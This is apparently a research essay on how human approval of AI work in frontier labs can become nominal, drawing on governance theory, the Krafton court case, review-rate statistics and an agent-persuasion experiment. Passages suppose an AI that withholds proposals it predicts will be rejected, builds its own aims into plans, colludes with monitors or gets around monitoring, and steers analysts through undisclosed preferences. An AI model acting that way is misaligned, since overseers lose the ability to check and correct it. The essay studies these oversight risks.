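Formal approval is only one part of a decision. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides the decision process into four steps. Initiation produces proposals, ratification selects the ones to carry out, implementation carries them out, and monitoring measures how the people responsible performed and rewards them accordingly. It calls initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control".

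"Separation of Ownership and Control" (Fama and Jensen, 1983) argues that organisations whose managers don't bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions survive partly by separating decision management (proposing and carrying out decisions) from decision control (approving and monitoring them). A division head who proposes and builds a factory shouldn't also be the only one to approve it and judge the result. Small firms can let the same few people do both, because those people usually own the firm and bear the losses from their own mistakes. An AI system may have more of the relevant knowledge than anyone else in a company, which is the usual reason for combining the roles, but it doesn't own the company and can't be made to bear the losses.

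AI agents might draft the plan for a training run, carry it out and report the results, while the chief scientist formally ratifies the plan by signing it. The chief scientist learns about earlier runs mostly through monitoring. If the agents also do the monitoring, the chief scientist has to judge the plan largely on the agents' own account of their record. Handing over monitoring can therefore weaken ratification even if the same person still signs. Using one AI system to check another restores some separation between doing the work and monitoring it, but only if the two systems don't share goals or blind spots.

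By the same reasoning, leaders may keep real authority over a project they know little about if they have independent reports on its results and can stop it in time. Aghion and Tirole describe such an arrangement, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the principal reviews the project afterwards. Because stopping a project is expensive once it has started, she stops it only when the loss from continuing is large. This works well for an experiment that a company can abandon next week, but much less well for releasing a model's weights, which nobody can take back.

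### What recent models add

Economists have begun to put AI into models like these. In *AI as Strategist* (2025), Gans presents what he calls a thought experiment in which an AI takes responsibility for an organisation's strategy. He assumes that AI is better than people at analysis where data are plentiful but has trouble convincing them where the answer depends on judgment. A strategist can get others to follow a plan by controlling their decisions or by persuading them that the plan is right. A more credible strategist needs less control, so an AI needs the least formal authority where it is strongest.

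Gans treats this result as practical guidance and suggests that organisations give AI more control as it proves itself. The result also means that leaders who keep every formal right may have kept very little control, since a credible AI can have control without those rights. The important question is whether the AI deserves its credibility. In the worked example, the principal who believes that α is 0.9 finds the adviser equally credible whether the true figure is 0.9 or 0.2.

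*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models what happens to the board when a chief executive has an AI adviser. A chief executive who can't assess a deal alone may ask the board for help, but asking suggests that the executive isn't very able, which raises the risk of dismissal. AI offers a private and almost free alternative, so the executive tells the board less. The firm's best response is to choose directors who are friendlier to the chief executive and monitor less closely, because the executive will tell a less threatening board more.

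Ferreira and Li find that giving the board its own AI helps, but reverses the effect only if AI improves the directors' skills considerably more than the chief executive's. Their result is theoretical and assumes a single unified board, and they don't show that boards have changed in this way. The model is still a reason to think that AI advice could weaken two layers of approval at once. A chief executive might study proposals less because the AI is good, and the board might hear less from the chief executive for the same reason.

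Other theorists have studied whether AI should also hold formal authority. Ferreira and Li cite a 2020 paper by Athey and colleagues that adds an AI agent to Aghion and Tirole's model, and a 2025 paper by Zhong on decisions that pass through several layers of people and machines. Zhong compares the errors that each layer corrects with the new ones it introduces, and finds that AI is typically best as the final decision maker. A person with the last word can undo a good decision as well as a bad one, so requiring final human approval isn't automatically safer. The case for giving AI the last word depends on it making fewer costly errors than the person, and leaders in a rubber-stamp scenario can no longer check whether it does.

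### Approval rates and the counterfactual test

The rate at which people approve an AI system's proposals is a poor measure of who holds real authority, because a reviewer who catches every flawed proposal can have the same rate as one who misses nearly all of them. Suppose that an AI system makes 1,000 proposals and 20 of them have a serious flaw. A perfect judge approves 980, or 98%, and a reviewer who approves everything has a rate of 100%. A third reviewer, who refuses 20 proposals at random, also approves 98% but stops fewer than one flawed proposal on average.

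The comparison gets harder when the AI can predict which proposals the perfect judge will reject. It can withhold those 20 and submit only the other 980. The judge then approves everything, just as the rubber stamp does. Aghion and Tirole mention this problem when they discuss counting how often a superior overrules subordinates. They suggest also looking at other evidence, such as whose interests the decisions serve and whom people in the organisation try to win over.

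A better test is whether the people with formal authority would have refused the proposal if it had been bad. An AI system is the de facto decision maker for a type of decision when the outcome follows its proposals, even where those people would have refused them if they had understood them. This definition doesn't require the AI to have intentions, bad or otherwise, or to have ever made a bad proposal.

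"Bad" must mean bad by the approver's own standards, compared with the available options. In the story about competing AIs, the American officials who approve Elara-3's treaty have few options, but their approval alone doesn't mean that Elara-3 decided for them.

Who decides is usually a matter of degree and varies with the subject. Someone who stops 15 of the 20 flawed proposals has much more control than someone who stops two, unless the five that get through are the ones that matter. A chief scientist may be excellent at spotting a badly designed experiment but unable to find the flaw in a safety case. In that case, AI decides whether the company considers its models safe, even though it doesn't run the company.

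The test is incomplete, because an approver can refuse every bad proposal and still never see the best one, as might happen to the President with Safer-3's list of strategies. To find out who controls the agenda, we must also ask whether the approver would have noticed that a good option was missing.

A list of past approvals can't show who decides, because the test is about proposals that may never have been made. A company can estimate the answer by planting flaws, as Pistillo and colleagues propose, or by closely examining the cases where someone refused.

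### Three hard cases

A chief scientist might follow an AI adviser's every recommendation for two years, with excellent results. Her record would look the same whether she or the AI was making the decisions. She makes them if she reads each proposal carefully and would have caught a flawed one, even though she happens to agree with the AI every time. But if she stopped reading after the first month, the AI makes them, and makes them well.

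In Aghion and Tirole's model, the second chief scientist may be behaving sensibly. As α and e both approach 1, her best choice of E approaches zero, and she loses almost nothing by signing without reading. Calling the AI the "de facto decision maker" therefore doesn't imply that anyone has done something wrong. Whether she is right to rely on the AI depends on how good her evidence about α is.

She might also leave small matters to the AI on purpose. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from cases where a superior may know that a subordinate's choice isn't the best one but let it pass to encourage initiative, while still intervening when the stakes are high. A chief scientist who lets the AI choose minor experiments but would stop a reckless training run keeps real authority over training runs. But she has to be able to tell which decisions are minor, and if the AI sorts them for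 her, she has to check its sorting.

A board that trusts its chief executive may approve nearly every proposal for years, yet few people would conclude that the company has no governance. Some boards fail the test on individual decisions. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who first get involved when the annual report reaches them usually have no choice but to approve it. But such a board can still have real authority over who runs the company, if it would notice poor results and replace the person responsible.

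This second kind of control carries over to AI only in part. A board can compare its chief executive with other candidates, question former colleagues and tie pay to results. To replace an AI adviser, leaders need a comparable one, which OpenBrain's committee lacked, and a way to judge the current adviser's performance without relying on it. The test must therefore specify which decision it covers. People can nominally approve each research proposal and have real authority over which AI makes the proposals, but only while they could actually switch to another AI.

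Adding more people to the board may not help. If several principals share the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to study it and more reason to leave that work to the others. In the worked example with the weaker adviser, splitting the benefit equally between two principals lowers the chance that at least one of them knows the best project from 0.55 to 0.38. Aghion and Tirole show that adding principals can instead raise this chance when learning more would take one person much more effort, since two people can share the work. Principals with conflicting interests may also study more, because they don't trust one another's judgment.

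A Delaware court case provides a real example of an executive who acted on AI advice. The South Korean games company Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if revenue was high enough. The contract left operational control of the studio with its two founders and Ted Gill, who became its chief executive, and Krafton could dismiss them only for cause. By May 2025, Krafton's forecasts showed that the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, would probably trigger a payment of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought he had agreed to a bad deal and began to consider firing all three.

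Vice Chancellor Will's opinion in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026) reconstructs what followed. On 2 June, Krafton's head of corporate development warned Kim that dismissing them probably wouldn't remove the obligation to pay and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim asked ChatGPT, which answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he then set up a task force called "Project X" to negotiate a cheaper deal or take over the studio. When he asked what to do if the negotiations failed, ChatGPT produced a plan that included appealing to the fans first, locking down the rights to publish the game and preparing material for a legal defence.

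Krafton followed most of this plan over the next month. It posted a message on the studio's websites and blocked the studio from releasing the game on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. At the end of June, a colleague told Kim that a takeover might be easier than a settlement, and Kim replied, "Set a date." Krafton dismissed the three on 1 July. In March 2026 the court ruled that Krafton had breached the contract, gave Gill his job back with full control of the studio, and extended the period for earning the payment. Troutman's *Time Back on the Clock* (2026) puts the extension at 258 days. The court left damages to a second phase of the case.

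*AI as executive advisor* (Engelland, 2026) describes Kim as a leader who wanted an AI that agreed with him. That is broadly fair, but by the court's account he asked the same chatbot a different question and didn't need to find a more agreeable one. He also had human advice. The ruling shows that he had brought in Krafton's legal department by the end of May, whereas Gioino (2026), in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million*, writes that he opened ChatGPT instead of calling his lawyers.

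Kim, rather than ChatGPT, made the decision to fight the payment, and made it badly, though ChatGPT had a large influence on how Krafton fought. The outcome didn't simply follow what ChatGPT proposed. When it gave an answer that Kim disliked, he kept looking for a way out of the payment, as he had after his own colleague's warning. If ChatGPT had recommended paying in full, he would very probably have ignored it. Krafton's review of the plan still clearly failed, because nobody there stopped a plan that served the company badly.

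The distinction matters for rubber-stamp scenarios because an approver like Kim is easily influenced about how to reach a goal, even though he is hard to talk out of the goal itself. An AI with its own aims could build them into a plan that promised what he wanted, without having to change his mind. He would probably examine that plan less critically than one that disappointed him.

The court could separate Kim's part from ChatGPT's because it had internal messages, testimony and the text of the plan. But Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the one containing the answer that the payment would be hard to cancel. The court knew of that answer because he had complained about it to a colleague. Applying the counterfactual test to a frontier AI company would require the same kind of record, including the advice that its leaders rejected.

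## Why human review falls behind AI work

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses one AI to help check another because its staff can't keep up. A company that wanted people to do all the checking would have to make its agents wait for reviewers to catch up. The faster the agents work, the more output the company loses during each wait.

### What it costs to keep people in the cycle

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer helps less and less if part of the work can't be divided among them. Pistillo and colleagues apply his argument, now called Amdahl's law, to AI R&D. Once AI does most of a research process, the steps people still perform limit its speed. If those steps took a share h of the original time, and AI does everything else s times faster, the whole process runs 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster.

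Suppose a research project takes 50 working days, 10 of which (20%) are spent on human review. AI that works 10 times faster than people does the other 40 days' work in four days. With human review, the project now takes 14 days, which is 3.6 times faster than before. If AI also does the review at the same speed, the project takes five days, which is 10 times faster than before. The table also includes a company that keeps its human reviewers but gives them one day instead of ten.

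| Speed of AI work | Ten days of human review | One day of human review | AI does the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human speed | 14 days (3.6 times faster) | 5 days (10 times faster) | 5 days (10 times faster) |
| 100 times human speed | 10.4 days (4.8 times faster) | 1.4 days (36 times faster) | 0.5 days (100 times faster) |

When AI works at 10 times human speed, full human review makes the project take almost three times as long as it otherwise would. At 100 times human speed, the project takes about 21 times as long. However fast the AI becomes, the project still takes at least ten days, a fifth of the original time.

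A company can get much of this gain without handing review to AI. If it cuts human review from ten days to one, the same person still signs with the same formal authority, but has a tenth of the time to find a problem. This may be the easiest route to nominal approval, because the company can tighten deadlines gradually without anyone thinking of it as a change in who decides. Pistillo and colleagues expect the volume and speed of AI work to push reviewers to either rubber-stamp it or pass the review to more AI agents.

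The example simplifies real research, where agents can start another project while a person reviews the last one. But a reviewer who takes ten days over each project can approve only about 25 a year, and the rest will queue. Hiring more reviewers helps if the company can find people who understand the work. Computing power may also be scarcer than reviewers' time. Pistillo and colleagues cite an interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown for the estimate that a company employing all the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of the computing power, would probably make less progress than it does today. When experiments have to wait for chips anyway, another day of review adds little delay.

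Competition makes delays more harmful to a company. With AI at 100 times human speed, a company that kept ten days of human review would finish one project while a rival that had handed review over to AI finished about 20. Anthropic has written, in a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, that once models help build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". A company that believes this has a reason to cut review even if it would prefer everyone to be more careful. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Rules that bind every company would ease the pressure to cut review, which one company's restraint can't do.

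Companies can resist this pressure, as Anthropic did when it put off pre-training its next model. But that was one large, public decision for which the company could expect some credit. Nobody outside the company notices when an engineer spends an extra hour reading an agent's code, so competition probably reduces this kind of review sooner.

### How much work people review

Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI R&D needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check, raising the stakes of each decision, making results harder to understand and leaving fewer people with hands-on knowledge. It can also narrow the gap, because AI may make fewer errors than people, free researchers to spend more time on review and give them better tools for it. Agents also leave detailed logs and can be monitored continuously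 in a way that human staff would not accept. But a company may still skip checks that it has the staff to carry out.

In October 2026 Anthropic released a study of its own workforce, which found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Agents pause for instructions, decisions, feedback and approvals, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* At that rate, an agent in a ten-hour session works for two hours and waits for eight. Doubling the agent's speed would save only one hour, while removing the waits would save eight.

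The 80% figure does not mean that Anthropic loses four fifths of its potential research, because employees run several agents at once and one agent often waits while its user deals with another. The figure also combines time spent waiting for a careful review with time spent waiting for a user who is away. It does show that Anthropic could save the most time by reducing these waits, and an agent that asks for approval less often would avoid many of them.

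Business Today reports that the share of Anthropic employees' interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. But by August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. According to Inc. Russia, the study estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced.

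OpenAI published comparable figures in November. Pistillo and colleagues report that its research organisation uses 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) explains that a workday means eight hours of continuous agent work, and adds that more than a tenth of researchers were running at least 16 agents at once by mid-October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) puts the increase since May at elevenfold.

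At this rate, each researcher's agents together work about 46 hours a day. A researcher who set aside two hours a day for checking would have less than three minutes for each hour of agent work. That may be enough to check an hour spent watching a training run, but not an hour spent rewriting the code for a safety test. Agent hours are therefore only a rough guide to how much there is to review.

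The agents aren't yet reliable enough to go unchecked. OpenAI estimates that, without human intervention, they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

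### The estimate that people review under 0.01%

Pistillo and colleagues write that human staff review less than 0.01% of AI agent activity inside these companies. They base this on separate disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's figures come from a March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. They imply that its monitoring system escalated for review between 0.001% and 0.01% of the agents' trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. The headline number is the top of this range.

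Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues worked it out. Anthropic reports that its AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 million to 100 million. People read about 50 of these, at most one in a million (0.0001%), so "less than 0.01%" is a very cautious upper bound.

The estimate counts only cases that reach dedicated safety reviewers after AI monitors have flagged them. It leaves out the researcher who reads an agent's results before using them, the engineer who checks a colleague's AI-written code, and the executive who studies a risk report. Pistillo and colleagues specify "dedicated human safety review" in the body of their report but not in its summary. Nobody has published the share of agent work that any person looks at, but it must be far higher than one in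 10,000.

The data also have gaps. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform. OpenAI's figures predate the elevenfold growth in agent use and count cases sent for review, whether or not anyone reviewed them thoroughly. The percentages also give every transcript equal weight, although a monitor that works well sends people the few transcripts that matter most.

The absolute number is still informative, because about 50 transcripts a week is a small team's work, and the team can't grow quickly in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At the current pace, people would need 100 weeks to read them all. They could surely work faster in a crisis, but how much faster is unknown.

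A low review rate doesn't by itself make human approval of a company's major decisions nominal. The chief executive could read every proposal for a training run carefully even if people read almost none of the transcripts behind it. But the proposal would rest on a large body of work that the chief executive knows only through AI summaries, and the chief executive might find nobody on the staff who had read more.

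### Losing the knowledge that review needs

More time for review helps only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a system can make it harder to oversee, partly because the overseers' own abilities decline (recounted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026: *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). A company keeps a person in charge to deal with whatever the machine gets wrong. As the machine improves, that person gets less practice, and the remaining problems are likely to be the difficult ones.

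Experiments have begun to test whether AI has this effect on programmers. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Using AI didn't make them significantly faster on average, and it impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code. A person needs those last two skills to check an agent's code.

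These experiments concern people learning something new, so they don't show that an expert with 15 years' experience forgets how to read code after a year of delegating it. But AI research changes quickly, so even experts have to keep learning new systems, many of which are now built largely by agents. Companies also need to train the next generation of experts. Inc. Russia reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires. If juniors used to learn the systems by writing routine code, fewer people will now learn them that way.

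Some researchers say they are already losing track. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who has days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, writes that people are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research done by models, and that he barely looks at raw code himself. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, says staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of Astra, the company's flagship model, to read what another produced. He says people were still reading the code about one model generation ago.

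These remarks come from a few people who chose to speak, and people who understand their code well have less reason to post about it. But Anthropic made a similar admission more formally in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model's testing. In a passage quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, the company wrote that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". The company also warned there that staff may rely on AI for tasks that affect the integrity of evaluations. If they do, the loss of understanding would also affect the evidence leaders use to judge safety.

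### Code review in open-source AI projects

Frontier AI companies don't publish their code reviews, so Bodkin and colleagues studied projects that do. Their data cover 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The repositories had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and developers merge it when they accept it. In most projects, someone other than the author is supposed to review it first.

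The study compares October 2025 to June 2026 with the first three months of 2024, when the researchers found none of the signs of AI agents they looked for. It counts only reviews, comments and merges within eight weeks of a pull request's submission, so that all periods are treated alike. The researchers detected AI use from the marks that coding tools leave in a project's records. By spring 2026, they found these marks in 17% of pull requests. Because many tools leave no marks, this is a minimum for AI use.

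Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted rose from about 6,300 lines in the first quarter of 2024 to 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 183%. For those who showed signs of using AI, the increase was 202%.

Reviewers still look at most of these changes. Excluding accounts that submit code in bulk, a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. For those with signs of AI use, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower. Giving more weight to projects with more core contributors eliminates this difference, so the gap may reflect which projects use AI most.

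By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024 on pull requests with signs of AI use, and 46% as many on the others. Since the amount of code also grew, this suggests that reviewers make about as many comments as before but spread them over roughly three times as much code. For contributors who use AI, 3.02 times as much code with 0.36 times as many comments per line gives 1.1 times as many comments. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different groups of pull requests.

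Review was weakest for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of what these accounts merged in early 2024, but only 24% by March 2026. In projects active throughout the study, the review rate fell only to about 40%. The accounts' share of merged pull requests grew from 4.7% to 15.2%. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone and draw no conclusion about how much AI they use.

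The decline in comments doesn't prove that reviewers understand less. AI may write cleaner code that needs fewer comments, or developers may discuss it elsewhere. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would comment on and AI tools may produce in large numbers. Open-source projects also differ from frontier AI companies, where staff have more at stake and more colleagues to ask. Still, one would expect this pattern if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention. The share of changes with a reviewer's name on them barely moved while comments per line fell by more than half, so a company's review rate can be misleading.

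### Sampling and AI reviewers

One objection is that managers have never read everything. A research director with 200 staff reads summaries, asks questions and looks closely at a few projects, and nobody concludes that the staff run the laboratory. Factories test samples of what they make. Programmers almost never read the machine code compiled from their programs, yet higher-level languages let them build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. Chan and colleagues compare AI R&D to this case.

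Many users of AI agents already work this way. In Anthropic's data on its coding tool Claude Code, new users let the agent proceed without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of work steps compared with 5%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching for trouble, which may be better oversight. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying that Anthropic is moving towards a further stage, in which a person monitors hundreds or thousands of agents "by exception".

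The comparison with managers leaves out that they can question their staff. A research director who hasn't read the code can ask the engineer who wrote it why a test failed or whether a result was surprising. When agents write the code and other agents check it, there may be no person who has read it. The comparison with compilers is weak because a compiler translates instructions that a person has already written, and decades of use have shown that its errors are rare. An agent decides how to carry out a vague request, and a new model replaces it within months.

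Random sampling works well for common problems. If 5% of transcripts contain a serious problem, a person who reads 50 at random has a 92% chance of seeing at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance is about 5%. A company could expect to notice that its agents were generally careless, but could easily miss one act of sabotage. At Anthropic, AI monitors choose the 50 or so transcripts that people read each week, rather than drawing them at random. This makes those transcripts much more likely to contain problems that the monitors can recognise, but doesn't help people find the problems that the monitors can't recognise.

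AI reviewers can read everything, so they are a natural way to catch rare problems, and they would work very well if their mistakes were independent. Suppose agents introduce 1,000 flaws and each AI reviewer catches 90% of those that reach it. One reviewer leaves 100 flaws, two leave ten and three leave one. But if all the reviewers overlook the same 50 flaws and each catch 90% of the rest, three reviewers leave about 51, and adding a hundred more would still leave 50.

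Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, or even collude with them. Shared blind spots are likely when the reviewer and the agent are copies of the same model, as in roon's description of Astra reading Astra, because whatever led the model to make a mistake may also lead it to accept that mistake. A model from another company would probably share fewer of the agent's blind spots, though companies train their models on much of the same text. Agents have sometimes got around the monitoring, so a company can't assume its AI reviewers see everything the agents do.

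To find out what AI reviewers miss, a person has to read some of the work they passed and understand it well enough to disagree. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors check whether staff still understand the work that well. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent transcripts to see which ones Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors miss, but neither company has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

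## Why people agree with the AI that advises them

Someone who understands the subject and has plenty of time to study an AI agent's proposal may still agree with it for reasons that have little to do with its quality. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin at Anthropic measured how far an agent can sway specialists.

### An experiment with 50 analysts

The researchers recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, which uses data to work out what causes what. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 of them worked with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and 11 chose to work without an AI agent. The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end a programme that gave farms expert advice.

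To estimate the programme's effect, each analyst had to choose how to measure productivity, how to compare results, which farms to include and how to weight the data. Each choice had two reasonable options. For example, productivity could mean the harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, as The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* explains. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the researchers didn't tell the analysts that it had a preference. The agent had to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

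The analysts picked the option the agents favoured 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agents had had no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports rates of 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for the farms to include. If the four choices were independent, about 55% of the analysts would have followed the agent on all of them, compared with 6% by chance.

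Some analysts stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent then argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

Many analysts also adopted the agent's reasons. Mediafax reports that 77% later explained at least one choice with an argument the agent had made, sometimes in almost the same words, but only 15% said that the argument came from AI. About half (52%) thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced this group about as much as it influenced those who said the agent's judgment had counted for more. A chief scientist's statement that she made up her own mind would therefore be weak evidence that she had.

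TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that people who follow a convincing and sound argument haven't given up their independence. That is fair to the individual analyst, who may sensibly choose one of two equally defensible options after hearing a good argument for it. But a coin flip determined which argument the analyst heard, and on most of the choices the analyst would presumably have accepted the opposite option had the coin landed the other way. So although the analysts understood the reasons they gave, those reasons didn't determine the outcome.

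Pistillo and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision. It is good evidence for choices between options of similar merit, but much weaker evidence about whether people would stop a bad proposal, because the agents had instructions to recommend only defensible options. By the counterfactual test, the agents decided how the analysts did their work, but we don't know whether the agents could have got a flawed analysis approved.

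Small choices can together determine a conclusion even when each one is defensible. An agent that wanted the cooperative to expand the programme could choose whichever combination of measure, method, farms and weighting made the programme look best. A reviewer who examined the four choices separately would find nothing wrong with any of them.

### How much the experiment can bear

The agents had a much weaker effect on the final recommendation than on the methodological choices. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when it didn't, a gap of 18 percentage points. Analysts chose a methodological option 86% of the time on average when the agent favoured it and 14% when it favoured the alternative, a gap of 72 points.

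The gap of 18 points is also statistically uncertain. TecnoAndroid reports a test on the overall recommendation, which included the option of extending the programme. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the agent had no effect, was 0.037 in the simple analysis and 0.069 in the main one, which adjusted for some participant characteristics. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Both tests were one-tailed, so they looked for an effect in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both values, putting both above 0.05.

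The researchers think the agent mattered less at this stage because the analysts already had their results and a threshold to compare them with, a 3–4% increase in productivity. The agent may still have had an indirect effect, because its earlier advice influenced the results. A threshold set in advance protects only the last step of a decision, so an adviser can still influence the steps that produce the number.

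The analysts with an agent finished in a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those without. Three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious methodological errors, as did six of the 11 who worked alone. These figures can't show that AI prevented errors, because the 11 chose to work alone and had less experience on average. The 86% figure doesn't have this problem, since it comes from coin flips within the group that used AI.

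A more important limit is that the researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure the effect, so the influence may well be weaker in ordinary use. But models have preferences even when nobody adds them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published tests of five frontier models, which found that each had consistent preferences. When the models advised simulated users about donations, all five gave advice in line with their own preferences. The tests do not show how many people would follow that advice.

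### Automation bias and accountability

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other available evidence. It can lead to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow the aid's wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, observed both errors among commercial pilots in a flight simulator. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This doesn't prove that accountability helps, because conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick therefore assigned accountability experimentally. Students doing a simulated flight task made fewer errors when the researchers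 held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

This is encouraging for frontier AI companies, whose executives sign their names to decisions and answer to a board, but newer research suggests that a motive to be right isn't always enough. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro with 3,132 participants, released in July 2026. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When given deliberately wrong AI suggestions, they admitted ignorance far less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

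The difference may be that people in the flight simulators could find the answer by checking other instruments, and accountability gave them a reason to check. Wanting to be right helps little when someone can't work out the answer to a hard question. If so, accountability would make a chief executive more careful with a proposal when she can check the evidence, but mostly more anxious when she can't.

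Expertise doesn't remove the problem either. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers who interpreted cases with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. In another experiment, estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience let a manipulated listing price sway their valuations as much as students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it.

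People can also rely on AI too little. Anthropic interviewed 125 scientists about their use of AI, and 91% wanted more help from it in their research. But according to The Decoder's *70% of creative professionals fear stigma over AI use, Anthropic study finds*, checking its results often took them as much time as it had saved. Interviews can't show how much of that checking was necessary, but these show that some experts check AI's work even when they save no time by using it. It would be hard to get such people to approve an AI's decisions without checking them.

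### Who drafts the options

An adviser can influence a decision just by drafting the options, as Safer-3 does with the President's list of strategies, and the person deciding may not notice. Requarth distinguishes between noticing that a suggestion is wrong and noticing that your view of the problem has changed. A scientist can reject every comment an AI makes on a grant application and still spend the week on the weaknesses it mentioned.

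An agent's existing beliefs also affect how it summarises evidence. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested this by giving agents identical numbers with different descriptions. One version presented a claim the model was inclined to accept, another presented a claim that contradicted its beliefs, and a neutral version left out the subject. In all three domains studied, agents most often concluded that the claim was true when it fitted their beliefs and least often when it contradicted them.

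It can be reasonable for an AI agent to demand stronger evidence for a claim it finds surprising, as a good scientist does. But the person who receives its conclusion may not know which beliefs went into it, or may assume that the agent holds different ones. A leader who wrongly thinks her agent is sceptical of a new safety method will be too impressed when it reports that the method works.

Warning people about an AI's bias doesn't seem to reduce its influence much. In a study in *Science Advances* that Requarth describes, people wrote essays on topics such as the death penalty while an AI tool suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their opinions shifted in the direction of the bias. Most called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and the shift remained whether the researchers warned them beforehand or explained the bias afterwards.

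Asking several colleagues is the usual defence against a slanted briefing, but it works less well if they all use the same AI. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) studied agents that people helped design to represent their own preferences. The agents' answers were more alike than the people's, and matched them best where people mostly agreed. Mediafax reports that the Anthropic researchers have a similar worry, that several teams using models with the same preferences may reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

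### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

In a 2024 essay, *Crisp and Fuzzy Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Making a program run faster is crisp because anyone can time the program. Deciding which line of safety research should get the most computing power is fuzzy because experts disagree about what a good answer looks like and may have to wait years for evidence.

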